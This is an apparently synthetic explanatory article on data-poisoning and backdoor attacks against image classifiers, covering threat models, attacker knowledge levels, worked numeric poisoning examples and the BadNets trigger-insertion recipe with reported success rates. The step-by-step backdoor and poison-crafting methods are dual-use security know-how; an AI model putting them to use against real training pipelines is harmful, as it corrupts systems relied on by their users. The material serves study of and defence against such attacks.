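# White-box, training-time digital attacks on image classifiers and the threat model they assume

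## Image classifiers and the parts of a threat model

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Engineers collect thousands or millions of pictures with known labels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match those labels. Anyone who can tamper with the pictures before or during training can influence the finished program.

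In a white-box, training-time digital attack, "white-box" means that the attacker knows how the system and its training work, "training-time" means that the attack happens while the model is being trained, and "digital" means that the attacker sets the exact numbers stored in the image files. All three terms belong to a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

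Attackers can tamper with training data because many training sets come from sources the trainer does not control. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) mentions images scraped from the web, data gathered from a website's users, and academic collections drawn from social media, all of which outsiders can contribute to.

### Images, weights and training

A digital image is an array of whole numbers, usually between 0 and 255 (Li and Adeli, Stanford lecture, 2023). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Much of the research on attacks uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, split into 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In the binary version of the files, one byte holds the label, a number from 0 to 9, and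 the next 3,072 bytes hold the red, green and blue values in that order (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The image and its label are separate entries, and an attacker may be able to change one but not the other.

Johnson (2022) writes a classifier for these images as a function f(x, W), where x is the array of 3,072 numbers and W is a set of adjustable numbers called weights. The function outputs ten scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In the simplest version, a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the classifier needs 30,720 weights. The deep neural networks in the attack literature stack many layers of such sums with simple nonlinear steps in between. They have millions of weights, but their input and output have the same form. The engineer chooses the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, and training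 finds the weights.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Fleuret, in *Stochastic gradient descent*, writes it as a sum over the training examples of how bad the prediction is on each. A common choice is cross-entropy, which converts the ten scores into probabilities and counts −ln p as the loss for an image, where p is the probability of the correct class. An image adds about 0.1 to the sum if its correct class has a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if the probability is 10%.

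The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A small move of every weight against its entry therefore lowers the loss. In symbols the step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ),

where wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Running all 50,000 images through the network for a single step would take a great deal of memory, so trainers work with a small random batch at a time. The name for this is stochastic gradient descent. Gavves, in *Deeper into Deep Learning and Optimizations*, adds the caution that on a loss surface with many valleys nothing guarantees that the descent ends in the lowest one. Two runs from different random starting weights generally end with different weights, and for a poisoner this matters, because the same tampered data may work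 on one run and fail on the next.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues use batches of 128 images and go through the training set 40 times, which takes about 391 steps per pass and roughly 15,600 steps in all. Each step follows the combined gradient of the images in its batch, so an altered image changes every step whose batch includes it. If an attacker has altered 1% of the training set, a batch contains 1.28 altered images on average.

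### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker leaves the model's weights as they are and changes the pixels of the single image being classified, often using a gradient taken with respect to those pixels instead of the weights.

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The poisoned data changes the model's weights, so the model can later misclassify an image that the attacker never altered. Poisoning predates the current interest in images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

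### What a threat model has to state

Claims about attacks and defences can be compared only when the threat model for each is given, because a defence that stops someone who alters ten training images may fail against someone who alters five hundred. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on classifiers by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

An algorithm learns the model from data in the training stage, and the model then makes predictions on new inputs in the deployment stage. The attacker's goal is one of three kinds of security violation. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's use of the system, for instance by ruining the model's overall accuracy. An integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, such as the training data or the weights.

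*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, divides these goals more finely for poisoning attacks, according to whether the attack targets particular samples or any sample, and whether the attacker needs one specific wrong label or accepts any wrong label. The second distinction affects how hard the attack is. With ten classes there are nine wrong labels, so an attacker who needs a specific one must do more than cause an error.

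On capabilities, Vassilev and colleagues list six:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples.
- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters, for example by sending malicious updates where many parties train one model jointly.
- Testing data control: the attacker alters the inputs that the deployed model receives.
- Label limit: the attacker has no control over the labels of the training samples.
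- Source code control: the attacker modifies the learning code, such as its random number generator or a third-party library.
- Query access: the attacker submits inputs to the model and receives its predictions.

Unlike the others, the fourth entry takes something away from the attacker, so it is best read as a restriction on the first. Some attacks need several entries at once. For example, a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern is in the input, requires control of both training and testing data.

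An attacker's knowledge is separate from its capability. For example, an attacker may be able to read the training code but not change it. Knowledge ranges from white-box (everything) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing). Cinà and colleagues also include whether the attacker knows in advance which test samples the model should misclassify, a condition that earlier work had left implicit. Some attacks do not work without that knowledge.

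### One threat model written out

The example below uses limits from several CIFAR-10 experiments by Geiping and colleagues, and its goal, having a dog classified as a frog, is one of their test cases. It assumes that the attacker knows more than theirs does.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Stage | Training, from random starting weights |
| Goal | Integrity violation: the finished model labels one chosen test image, a dog, as "frog" |
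| Knowledge | White-box: the training data, the architecture and the training procedure; also the target image itself |
| Poison budget | 1% of the training set, which is 500 of 50,000 images |
| Perturbation bound (ε) | No stored value changes by more than 16 of 255 levels |
| Labels | Unchanged, and still correct to a human eye |
| Outside the attacker's control | The other 49,500 training images, the training code, the weights, the target image |
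| Success | After full training the model outputs "frog" for the target; any other wrong label counts as a failure |

The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, and the perturbation bound is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Under a bound of 16, a red value of 100 may become anything from 84 to 116. The bound applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, or about 1.5 million across 500 images.

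Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its random starting weights, the composition of the batches, or the random crops and flips applied to training images, so they call their setting gray-box. Because the outcome varies from run to run, they measure success as a rate. For CIFAR-10, they usually draw ten random cases, build one poisoned dataset for each, and train eight new models on each dataset.

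One illustration of the threat model is a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe, but can modify only a small part of the training set. A person looks over the whole set, but the modified images pass a cursory inspection and receive their correct labels. The operators train the system, check it on validation data, find nothing unusual and put it into service. It works properly until it classifies the attacker's bag as safe.

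In the CIFAR-10 version, the picture of the dog corresponds to the bag, and the label "frog" corresponds to "safe". The check on held-out data fails because one extra error among 10,000 test images changes the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The attack is easier in the experiment because the dog image is the same file, byte for byte, when the attacker prepares the poison and when the model classifies it, whereas a scanner would record the bag again from a different angle.

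The restrictions in the table rule out an easy solution, in which the attacker puts the target image into the training set with the wrong label and the model learns that label through ordinary training. Because the labels are fixed and only small changes are allowed, the attacker has to find 500 images that still visibly match their labels but together shift the weights so that the model classifies one particular dog as a frog. In the method of Geiping and colleagues, these images come from the class that the attacker wants the model to output, so here all 500 are frogs, a tenth of all the frogs in the training set.

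It is debatable how well these numbers describe a realistic attacker. The perturbation bound is a proxy for what a human checker would overlook. Anyone can verify it by subtracting one file from another, but the same change of 16 levels may be visible in a clear sky and invisible in foliage. Geiping and colleagues print pairs of clean and poisoned photographs at bounds of 8 and 16 and judge them barely distinguishable. They also point out that an attacker could make other kinds of change, such as colour shifts or faint watermarks, which this bound does not describe. A percentage budget also needs careful reading, because the number of images it allows depends on the size of the training set. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, a budget of 0.1% allows more than 1,000 altered images, twice as many as the 1% budget allows on CIFAR-10.

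### Two senses of "training-time attack"

Vassilev and colleagues classify training-time attacks as poisoning attacks, in which an adversary interferes with the data or the model during training, against the trainer's interest. But trainers also attack their own models in adversarial training. They repeatedly compute adversarial examples and train the model on them with their correct labels, so that the finished model resists such inputs.

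The terms "white-box", "training-time" and "digital" can also describe adversarial training, in which the trainer uses access to the weights to attack the model during training by changing exact pixel values. The trainer does this so that other people's attacks will fail after deployment, whereas a malicious attacker wants the finished model to make an error. Most of the threat model also differs, because the trainer owns the dataset and has no need to hide, without the attacker's poison budget or need to get past whoever inspects the data. The malicious attack is the main subject here, and "training-time attack" without further qualification refers to it.

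## What "white-box" means before the model exists

For attacks on a finished model, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's type, its architecture and all its weights. The chapter describes a 2017 contest, organised by Google Brain, in which teams submitted attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. A white-box attacker can run an exact copy of the model and compute gradients on it. Because the copy gives the same answers as the original, they can also check in advance that an altered image will fool the model. The chapter divides black-box attackers into those who can probe the model, by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs, and those who cannot.

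A poisoner cannot meet this definition of white-box. The victim has not yet trained the model when the poisoner prepares the images, so there are no weights to know. Training a copy on the clean data does not supply them either, because the poisoned images will change the weights. In the example of the dog and the 500 altered frogs, the attack depends on the weights at the end of training, which depend on pixel values the poisoner is still choosing. The poisoner also has no model to probe, unless the victim already has an earlier version in service.

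### Knowing the procedure instead of the weights

Vassilev and colleagues give a broader definition that applies at both stages. Their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings the trainer chooses, such as the learning rate and batch size). A black-box attacker may still have query access. A gray-box attacker may know, for example, the architecture but not the weights, or the model and its weights but not the training data.

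A piece of notation makes the difference between the two definitions clearer. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the result of training as

θ = M(D),

where D is the dataset, M is the whole training procedure and θ is the list of finished weights. An attacker on a deployed model knows θ. A white-box poisoner knows M and D, and can therefore work out the weights that any altered dataset D̃ would produce, θ̃ = M(D̃), by running the training themselves. This is in one respect more than the deployment-time attacker has, since θ alone does not tell anyone how the model would have turned out on other data. It is also expensive, because every candidate dataset costs a full training run.

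The notation leaves out the random draws that set the starting weights, the batches, and the crops and flips. All these draws follow from a seed, a number that starts the program's random-number generator, so it is more accurate to write θ = M(D, s), where s is the seed. Sosnin and colleagues hold s fixed and assume the attacker knows its consequences. Vassilev and colleagues include neither the seed nor the weights during training in their list, and it is unclear whether they mean "full knowledge" to include them.

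### A ladder of knowledge

Since "full knowledge" can mean several things, it helps to list what there is to know about a training run, roughly from the easiest item to obtain to the hardest:

1. **The data distribution.** The attacker knows what sort of pictures the victim collects and can gather similar ones. That is enough to train a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's.
2. **The exact training data.** The attacker has every file, including the ones they cannot alter, and can calculate how the clean images will pull against the poisoned ones.
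3. **The architecture.** The attacker's surrogate has the same layers as the victim's model, so a gradient computed on one has the same entries as a gradient computed on the other.
4. **The hyperparameters and the augmentation.** Augmentation is the random cropping and flipping of training images. The attacker knows the rules for it, though not yet which crop a particular image will get.
5. **The random initialisation.** The attacker knows the weights from which training starts.
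6. **The batch order.** The attacker knows at which steps the poisoned images will come up, and which clean images will share their batches.
7. **The weights at every step.** The attacker knows the whole path from the starting weights to the finished model.

An attacker who has items 2 to 6 and also knows every random crop in advance can reach the top item, the weights at every step, by repeating the training. They can also observe the weights directly, for example with read access to a server where the victim saves them during training. An attacker doesn't have to obtain the lower items in order, since a company may publish its architecture but keep its data private.

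Published threat models differ widely in how much they assume. Sosnin and colleagues assume all seven items because they want to compute the worst possible attack on a given training run and prove that no worse one exists. They achieve this only for small models with a single linear layer. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) present a backdoor attack called Eminence and test it in settings they call white-box, gray-box and black-box. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how few training labels an attacker has to change before a linear classifier can put one chosen test point in the class the attacker wants. The table compares these with the general definition from Vassilev and colleagues and the attack of Geiping and colleagues.

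| Threat model | Label its authors use | Training data | Architecture | Hyperparameters | Starting weights, batch order | Weights at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sosnin and colleagues | White-box | Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vassilev and colleagues | White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Feng and colleagues | White-box | Distribution | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
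| Geiping and colleagues | Gray-box | Images to be altered | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Black-box | Exact | Model family | No | No | No |

The labels do not track how much an attacker knows. The white-box attacker of Feng and colleagues has a small dataset from the same distribution as the victim's and a model of the same architecture. The gray-box attacker of Geiping and colleagues has about as much. Gupta and colleagues call their attacker black-box because the victim's training procedure is hidden, yet this attacker has the entire training set, which the white-box attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow* does not. Comparing success rates by label alone therefore means comparing attackers with quite different advantages.

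In practice, Geiping and colleagues need even less than the table suggests. Their gradient-matching method uses the images to be altered and one set of trained weights, and does not require precise knowledge of the rest of the training set. For ImageNet, they can take those weights from a public model instead of training a classifier themselves. The public weights are a surrogate, because the victim starts from new random weights and ends up with different ones. Downloading the public model therefore does not move the attacker up to item 5 or item 7.

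Gupta and colleagues consider an attacker who knows neither the loss nor the training algorithm. They define the robustness of a dataset as the smallest number of label changes after which some classifier in the family fits every label and also gives the test point the desired class. In one case, changing two labels among thousands can allow a handwritten 0 to be classified as a 4. Without knowing the loss or the algorithm, however, the attacker can establish only that such a classifier exists, not whether the victim's training will produce it. An attacker with items 4 to 6 could find out by running the training.

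### Keeping knowledge apart from capability

Feng and colleagues let the attacker inject poisoned samples into the data collection in all three of their settings. The attacker cannot change the training procedure or the choice of model, even in the white-box setting. The settings differ only in what the attacker knows, so differences in results between them cannot come from what the attacker is allowed to change.

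Other work is less careful about this, according to Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They found that one "black-box" attacker in the earlier literature knew every feature that the victim's model used, whereas another had only the raw data. Their own framework, FAIL, describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features of an example the attacker can read. A feature is an attribute that the classifier takes as input.
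- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including whether its class, its training method and its parameters are secret.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has, and whether they are enough to train a good surrogate.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can modify, and what side effects the modifications have.

Features, Algorithm and Instances describe the attacker's knowledge, and Leverage describes the attacker's capability. Suciu and colleagues distinguish Features from Leverage as "readable" versus "writable" features. Their motivating example is a commercial malware detector that uses a publicly known architecture, private data from customers' machines, and a mixture of public and undisclosed features. Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes an attacker on that system well. With FAIL, an analyst can record that the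 attacker knows the algorithm, lacks the instances and can read some of the features.

For digital attacks on image classifiers, the Features dimension is usually the least interesting, because the input features are pixel values that anyone with the file can read. Leverage matters more. Suciu and colleagues mention that a watermark could stop an attacker from modifying certain features of an image, which would reduce the attacker's leverage without changing their knowledge.

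Suciu and colleagues also use the dimensions to check published studies for unstated assumptions. For each study, they ask whether the threat model specifies the attacker's limits along a dimension and whether the experiments test the attack along it. One well-known evasion attack does not need the training set, and its description specifies complete knowledge of the model and its parameters but omits what the attacker knows about features. Such an omission can hide an unrealistic assumption.

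FAIL does not fit training-time attacks perfectly. It has no separate category for the seed or the batch order, which would have to go under Algorithm. Whether the classifier's parameters are secret also has no clear answer before the classifier exists.

### Attackers who adapt while training runs

The attackers on the ladder so far finish their work before training begins. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, call this static poisoning and study a stronger opponent, the dynamic adaptive adversary. This attacker watches the model as it learns and chooses each poisoned example based on everything that has happened up to then. The setting makes sense when a model keeps learning from new data, for instance when a company regularly updates it with feedback from users, some of whom may be hostile.

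At each step the learning algorithm takes the current weights θₜ and one new data point zₜ and produces the next weights:

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ).

The new point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability p, and otherwise from the clean data distribution. The attacker's point must lie within a permitted set, which may reflect a limit on the size of inputs or the attacker's wish to get past a filter for unusual data. The attacker can see the weights θₜ but can influence them only through the points they send.

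The simplest case in Bose and colleagues' work is an algorithm that estimates an average. Without its defensive terms, the update is θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ. Suppose that the true average is 5, all numbers must lie between 0 and 10, η is 0.1, and the attacker wants the estimate to be as far from 5 as possible in either direction. If chance has pushed the estimate to 5.3, the attacker's best number is 10, which moves the estimate to 5.77. If the estimate is 4.7, the best number is 0, which moves it to 4.23. If the attacker had chosen 10 beforehand, the estimate would have moved from 4.7 to 5.23, which is closer to the true average. Observing the weights helps here because the clean numbers arrive at random and the attacker cannot predict them.

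Bose and colleagues concede that an attacker who sees the full history may seem unrealistic. They put no limits on the attacker's knowledge because they want to bound the worst-case damage, and because earlier research has shown that an attacker with enough side knowledge can infer a model's hidden parameters from its predictions alone. Their analysis covers only mean estimation and binary linear classifiers, not deep networks for images.

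This attacker does not fit neatly on the ladder, because they know all the weights so far (part of item 7) but not the clean data still to come (item 2). Sosnin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything from the start, and they state that their setting also covers opponents who adapt during training. That is right as far as knowledge goes, because if the data, the seed and the procedure are all settled, the attacker can compute every future weight and learns nothing by watching the run. The attackers can still differ in capability, since in Sosnin and colleagues' formulation each altered example has a single version for the whole run. With 40 passes through the data, an attacker who could supply a new version of an image on every pass would have 40 chances to adjust it, and so would have more power over the data with the same knowledge.

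### Cases that test the definition

Under Sosnin and colleagues' assumptions, an attacker who knows everything except the seed is not white-box. It seems more sensible to count them as white-box, because in many runs the program picks the seed only when training starts, after the attacker has delivered the images. Until then, even the trainer does not know the seed. A definition that requires knowing the seed would exclude nearly every poisoner who has to act in advance. But if the training script sets a fixed seed, anyone who can read the script knows it.

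The seed still makes a difference to how well an attack can work. Let J(D̃, s) be 1 if the poisoned dataset D̃ succeeds on seed s and 0 if it fails. An attacker who does not know the seed has to pick one dataset for all seeds, and an attacker who does can pick the best dataset for each. Averaged over the possible seeds, written Eₛ, their success rates satisfy

max Eₛ[J(D̃, s)] ≤ Eₛ[max J(D̃, s)],

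where each maximum is over the datasets that the attacker may build. Say there are two equally likely seeds, that dataset A works only on the first of them and dataset B only on the other, and that no dataset works on both. Without the seed the attacker succeeds half the time, and with it always. So knowing the seed never harms the attacker, and a limit proved against someone who knows it also holds, on that run, against someone who does not. Sosnin and colleagues' guarantees apply to one particular seed, and a trainer who starts again with another would need a new calculation. The most informative practice is to use "white-box" for knowledge of the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and to state separately whether the attacker knows the seed.

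Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new data. If the starting model is public, the attacker can download the victim's initial weights and so obtain item 5 with almost no effort. Many victims also train only the last layer and keep the others fixed. The fixed layers form a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers for the last layer to classify. The attacker can compute those numbers exactly for both the target image and the poisoned ones, and is then nearly in the position that Kurakin and colleagues describe for finished models. Geiping and colleagues point out that several earlier poisoning methods were built for this situation, in which the poison hardly affects the feature extractor, and that these methods do much worse when the victim trains a network from scratch.

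If the victim updates all the layers, the attacker knows the weights exactly at the start, but this knowledge goes out of date as training proceeds. Suciu and colleagues tested a case like this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on clean images, then updating the entire network with batches of 32 that contained 4, 16 or 32 poisoned images. Control over the make-up of a batch is again a capability. A poisoner who only contributes files to a large collection may know how the victim forms batches but cannot control it.

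An attacker may also know what defence the victim uses. Vassilev and colleagues count this as white-box knowledge, and experience with finished models supports them. Kurakin and colleagues describe defences that clean up an image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression or noise filtering. These defences failed against white-box attackers who knew about them but could work well against black-box attackers, and the winning defence in the contest was of this type. In training, the defence is part of the procedure M. For instance, a filter that discards suspicious images determines which images the model will learn from.

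One training-time defence, RONI ("reject on negative impact"), removes training examples that noticeably lower the model's performance. Suciu and colleagues observe that RONI relies on the secrecy of the training set, and that its evaluation did not cover attackers who know enough about other parts of the system. An attacker who knows the rule can look for examples that do little damage individually. A threat model that lists the data, architecture and hyperparameters but not the defence is therefore incomplete. The literature often calls an attack "adaptive" when its designer takes the defence into account. This is independent of whether the attacker adapts to the weights during training, as the attacker of Bose and colleagues does.

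The remaining case is an attacker who can read the weights during training but cannot change them. Both Sosnin and colleagues and Bose and colleagues assume this combination of white-box knowledge and limited capability. Vassilev and colleagues note that access to the data, the code or the parameters can be crucial for a stronger attack even if the attacker cannot modify them. An attacker who could also write to the weights would have what Vassilev and colleagues call model control, and could insert the error directly without designing poisoned images.

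An attacker who can still submit images during a training run can use what they observe to adjust the attack. If they submitted all the poisoned images before the run began, watching it can't help them with that run, though it may help them prepare for the next one. An attacker's capabilities can also give them knowledge. For example, one who can modify the random-number generator in the training code can choose the seed instead of guessing it.

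## How attacks during training differ from attacks after deployment

An attack on a deployed model and an attack on its training can have the same goal, such as making the model classify one picture of a dog as a frog, but they differ in what the attacker can change. Let f(x, θ) be the label that a classifier with weights θ gives to an image x, let x* be the target image, and let y* be the label the attacker wants for x*.

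At deployment the weights are finished, and the attacker looks for a change δ to the target image such that

f(x* + δ, θ) = y*, with no entry of δ larger than ε.

In training the target image stays as it is. The attacker looks for an altered dataset D̃ such that

f(x*, M(D̃, s)) = y*, with D̃ inside the poison budget and the perturbation bound,

where M is again the training procedure and s the seed. In the deployment problem θ is a constant. In the training problem the weights are a function of the very pixels the attacker is choosing.

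Cinà and colleagues write the training problem as two nested optimisations, known as a bilevel problem. In the inner one, the victim looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer one, the attacker chooses the poison so that those weights do what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the sum of the loss on ordinary validation images, to keep general accuracy high, and the loss on the target images with the attacker's labels. An attacker who wants to ruin the model's accuracy instead maximises the loss on ordinary images. This is harder because the victim is minimising the loss on data from the same distribution.

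When a poisoner inserts images, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) writes the altered dataset as X′ = X ∪ P, where X is the clean data and P is the set of injected examples. The problem otherwise has the same form.

### One example, attacked both ways

A model small enough to train by hand illustrates the difference. Each image is two numbers, the model has two weights, and the predicted label is the sign of the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For an image with true label y, which is +1 or −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Its gradient with respect to the weights is −y p x, where p = 1/(1 + exp(y w·x)) is the probability the model gives the wrong label. When both weights are zero, p is 0.5 for every image.

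The training set contains (0.2, 1) with the label +1 and (2, 0) with the label −1. Training starts at w = (0, 0) and takes one step of size 1 on the summed gradients:

w = 0.5 × (0.2, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (−0.9, 0.5).

The target image is (1, 2). Its score is −0.9 + 1.0 = +0.1, so the model labels it +1. The attacker wants the label to be −1.

An attacker at deployment knows the weights and can tell which way to change each number in the image. Raising the first number by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.09, and reducing the second by 0.1 lowers it by another 0.05. The altered image (1.1, 1.9) scores −0.04 and gets the label −1. For deep networks, methods such as FGSM and PGD use the gradient to find the direction in much the same way.

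The training-time attacker can't touch the target, but can alter the image (2, 0), though not its label. Changing it to (2, 0.5) gives

w = 0.5 × (0.2, 1) − 0.5 × (2, 0.5) = (−0.9, 0.25),

and the untouched target now scores −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. The model still classifies both training images correctly, with scores of +0.07 and about −1.68, so the training accuracy is 100% and gives nothing away.

The attacker can calculate this change in advance. Adding δ to an image with the label −1 shifts the weights by −δ/2, and so shifts the score of the target x* by −(δ·x*)/2. For a given length of δ, the effect is largest when δ points in the direction of x*. The poisoned image then becomes a little more like the target while keeping the label the attacker wants the target to have.

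That calculation assumes training starts at w = (0, 0). If training starts at w = (0, 0.5) instead, the same poison produces weights of about (−1.05, 0.60) and a target score of about +0.14. The poison lowers the score from the +0.83 it would have been otherwise, but not by enough for the attack to succeed. A larger change, to (2, 0.6), succeeds from both starts, and the model still classifies both training images correctly. An attacker who doesn't know the start can therefore use a more visible change to make the attack more reliable.

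| Case | Start | Image with label −1 | Finished weights (rounded) | Image the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−0.9, 0.5) | (1, 2) | +0.10 |
| Deployment-time attack | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−0.9, 0.5) | (1.1, 1.9) | −0.04 |
| Training-time attack | (0, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (−0.9, 0.25) | (1, 2) | −0.40 |
| Same poison, other start | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (−1.05, 0.60) | (1, 2) | +0.14 |
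| Larger change, other start | (0, 0.5) | (2, 0.6) | (−1.07, 0.53) | (1, 2) | −0.01 |

### Timing, persistence and the choice of target

The deployment-time attacker acts after training, so if they try (1.05, 1.95) and it still scores +0.03, they can immediately make a bigger change. The poisoner has to deliver (2, 0.5) before anyone knows whether training will start at (0, 0) or (0, 0.5), and finds out only after training whether it worked. A second attempt has to wait until the victim trains again.

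The deployment-time attack leaves the weights at (−0.9, 0.5), so the original (1, 2) still gets the correct label and the attacker must supply an altered image each time they want an error. The poisoned model misclassifies (1, 2) every time, with no further effort from the attacker, until someone updates the weights. One more step on the clean images would bring the target's score back to about +0.38. Even one more step on the poisoned images would bring it to about +0.19, because the attacker computed the poison for a single step. A poisoner therefore needs to know roughly how long the victim trains, or to find a poison that works for many training lengths.

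The two kinds of attack also harm different people. An attack after deployment affects only those who rely on the one altered prediction, while poisoning changes the model for all its users. In the example, poisoning flips the label of every image whose second number is between 1.8 and 3.6 times its (positive) first number. Someone else's image (1, 3), which had scored +0.6, now scores −0.15. A deep network can confine the damage much better than a straight line can. Cinà and colleagues describe a targeted attack as a dent in the decision boundary around the target, with nearly everything else still on the correct side. The target image may belong to someone who has nothing to do with the attack and submits it unaltered, and the attacker needs no access to it at that moment.

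The poisoner has to choose the target before the model is trained. Suppose the attacker decides after training that the image to misclassify is (1, 4). The clean model gives it +1.1 and the poisoned one +0.1, so it keeps its correct label and the attack fails. Someone attacking after deployment can choose the target at the time of the attack. Cinà and colleagues warn that an attack built for particular test images shouldn't be expected to work on others, even in the same class.

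### Backdoors as a border case

With a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger before training instead of a target image. Let T(x) be the image x with the trigger added. The attacker then wants

f(T(x), M(D̃, s)) = y* for nearly every image x,

including images that don't exist yet. The price is that the attacker must alter the input at deployment as well, a combination that no other attack in the literature requires, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The alteration at deployment is much simpler than in an ordinary evasion attack, though, because the attacker adds the same pattern every time and doesn't have to compute anything from the weights.

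The classic demonstration comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. One of their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, and went as follows:

1. They chose a trigger, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and verified that this corner is dark in the clean images.
2. They picked training images at random and made copies with the trigger added.
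3. They gave each copy the label they wanted the trigger to produce, so that a 1 with the trigger might carry the label "5".
4. They put the copies into the training set and trained the network on everything.
5. They tested the finished network on unseen digits, with and without the trigger.

The clean network had an accuracy of 99.5%. Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger. In a harder version, the trigger was meant to make the network label every digit as the next one up, and this failed on 0.56% of images on average.

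BadNets also attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The attack also worked on a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it.

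In *BadNets*, the attacker is the trainer, so these results alone don't establish what a data poisoner can do. A user sends the architecture to an outside company, which trains the model however it likes and returns the weights. The user then checks their accuracy on validation images the company has never seen. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before the training error would converge, which an outsider who only contributes images can't do. They also used many backdoored images, which made up 10% of the training data in one successful case.

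*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) later removed the doubt by reproducing the method on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and an unmodified training procedure. It found that 75 mislabelled images with the trigger, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

### Why a simple trigger needs so little knowledge

The gradient in the two-number example also explains why an attacker can plant a backdoor with almost no knowledge of the model or the clean data. Suppose every image has a third number, x₃, for a corner pixel that is zero in all clean images. The gradient for its weight w₃ is −y p x₃, so clean images contribute nothing to it. Images with the trigger have a positive x₃ and all carry the attacker's label, say −1, so each of them lowers w₃ during training and no image raises it. After enough steps, w₃ can become negative enough for the trigger to outweigh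 the rest of the image.

None of this depends on the starting weights, the other training images or the exact number of steps, as long as there are enough steps. The argument holds approximately for ordinary photographs because, although the corner isn't always dark, an exact black-and-white pattern is rare there. Deep networks seem to do something comparable. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that respond specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, but groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

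Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested an attacker who knows neither the model nor any of the training data. Against face-recognition systems with about 600,000 training images, around 50 poisoned images (less than 0.01%) gave a success rate above 90%. Five were enough when the attacker wanted the system to misidentify variations of one particular picture, rather than any picture with a pattern on it.

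In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a 3 × 3-pixel white square on images of digits and clothing and changed their labels. They then trained two linear classifiers and a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on the answer. The attack's success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%. The trigger worked on every digit tested against the random forest, even though that model has no weights to adjust by gradient descent. On digits, the backdoor changed each model's clean accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points, whereas randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered the logistic-regression model's accuracy by 7.05 points. The evidence is limited because the experiments used only 8,000 training images per dataset, one random seed, and poison budgets of at least 5%.

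Wang, Li and Wong (2026) make a larger comparison in *DSA*. They assume an attacker who can alter training data but has no access to the victim's architecture or training procedure. The attacks they test include the original BadNets recipe, which they run on digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet (TinyImageNet). The table gives the share of images containing the trigger that the trained model assigned to the attacker's class.

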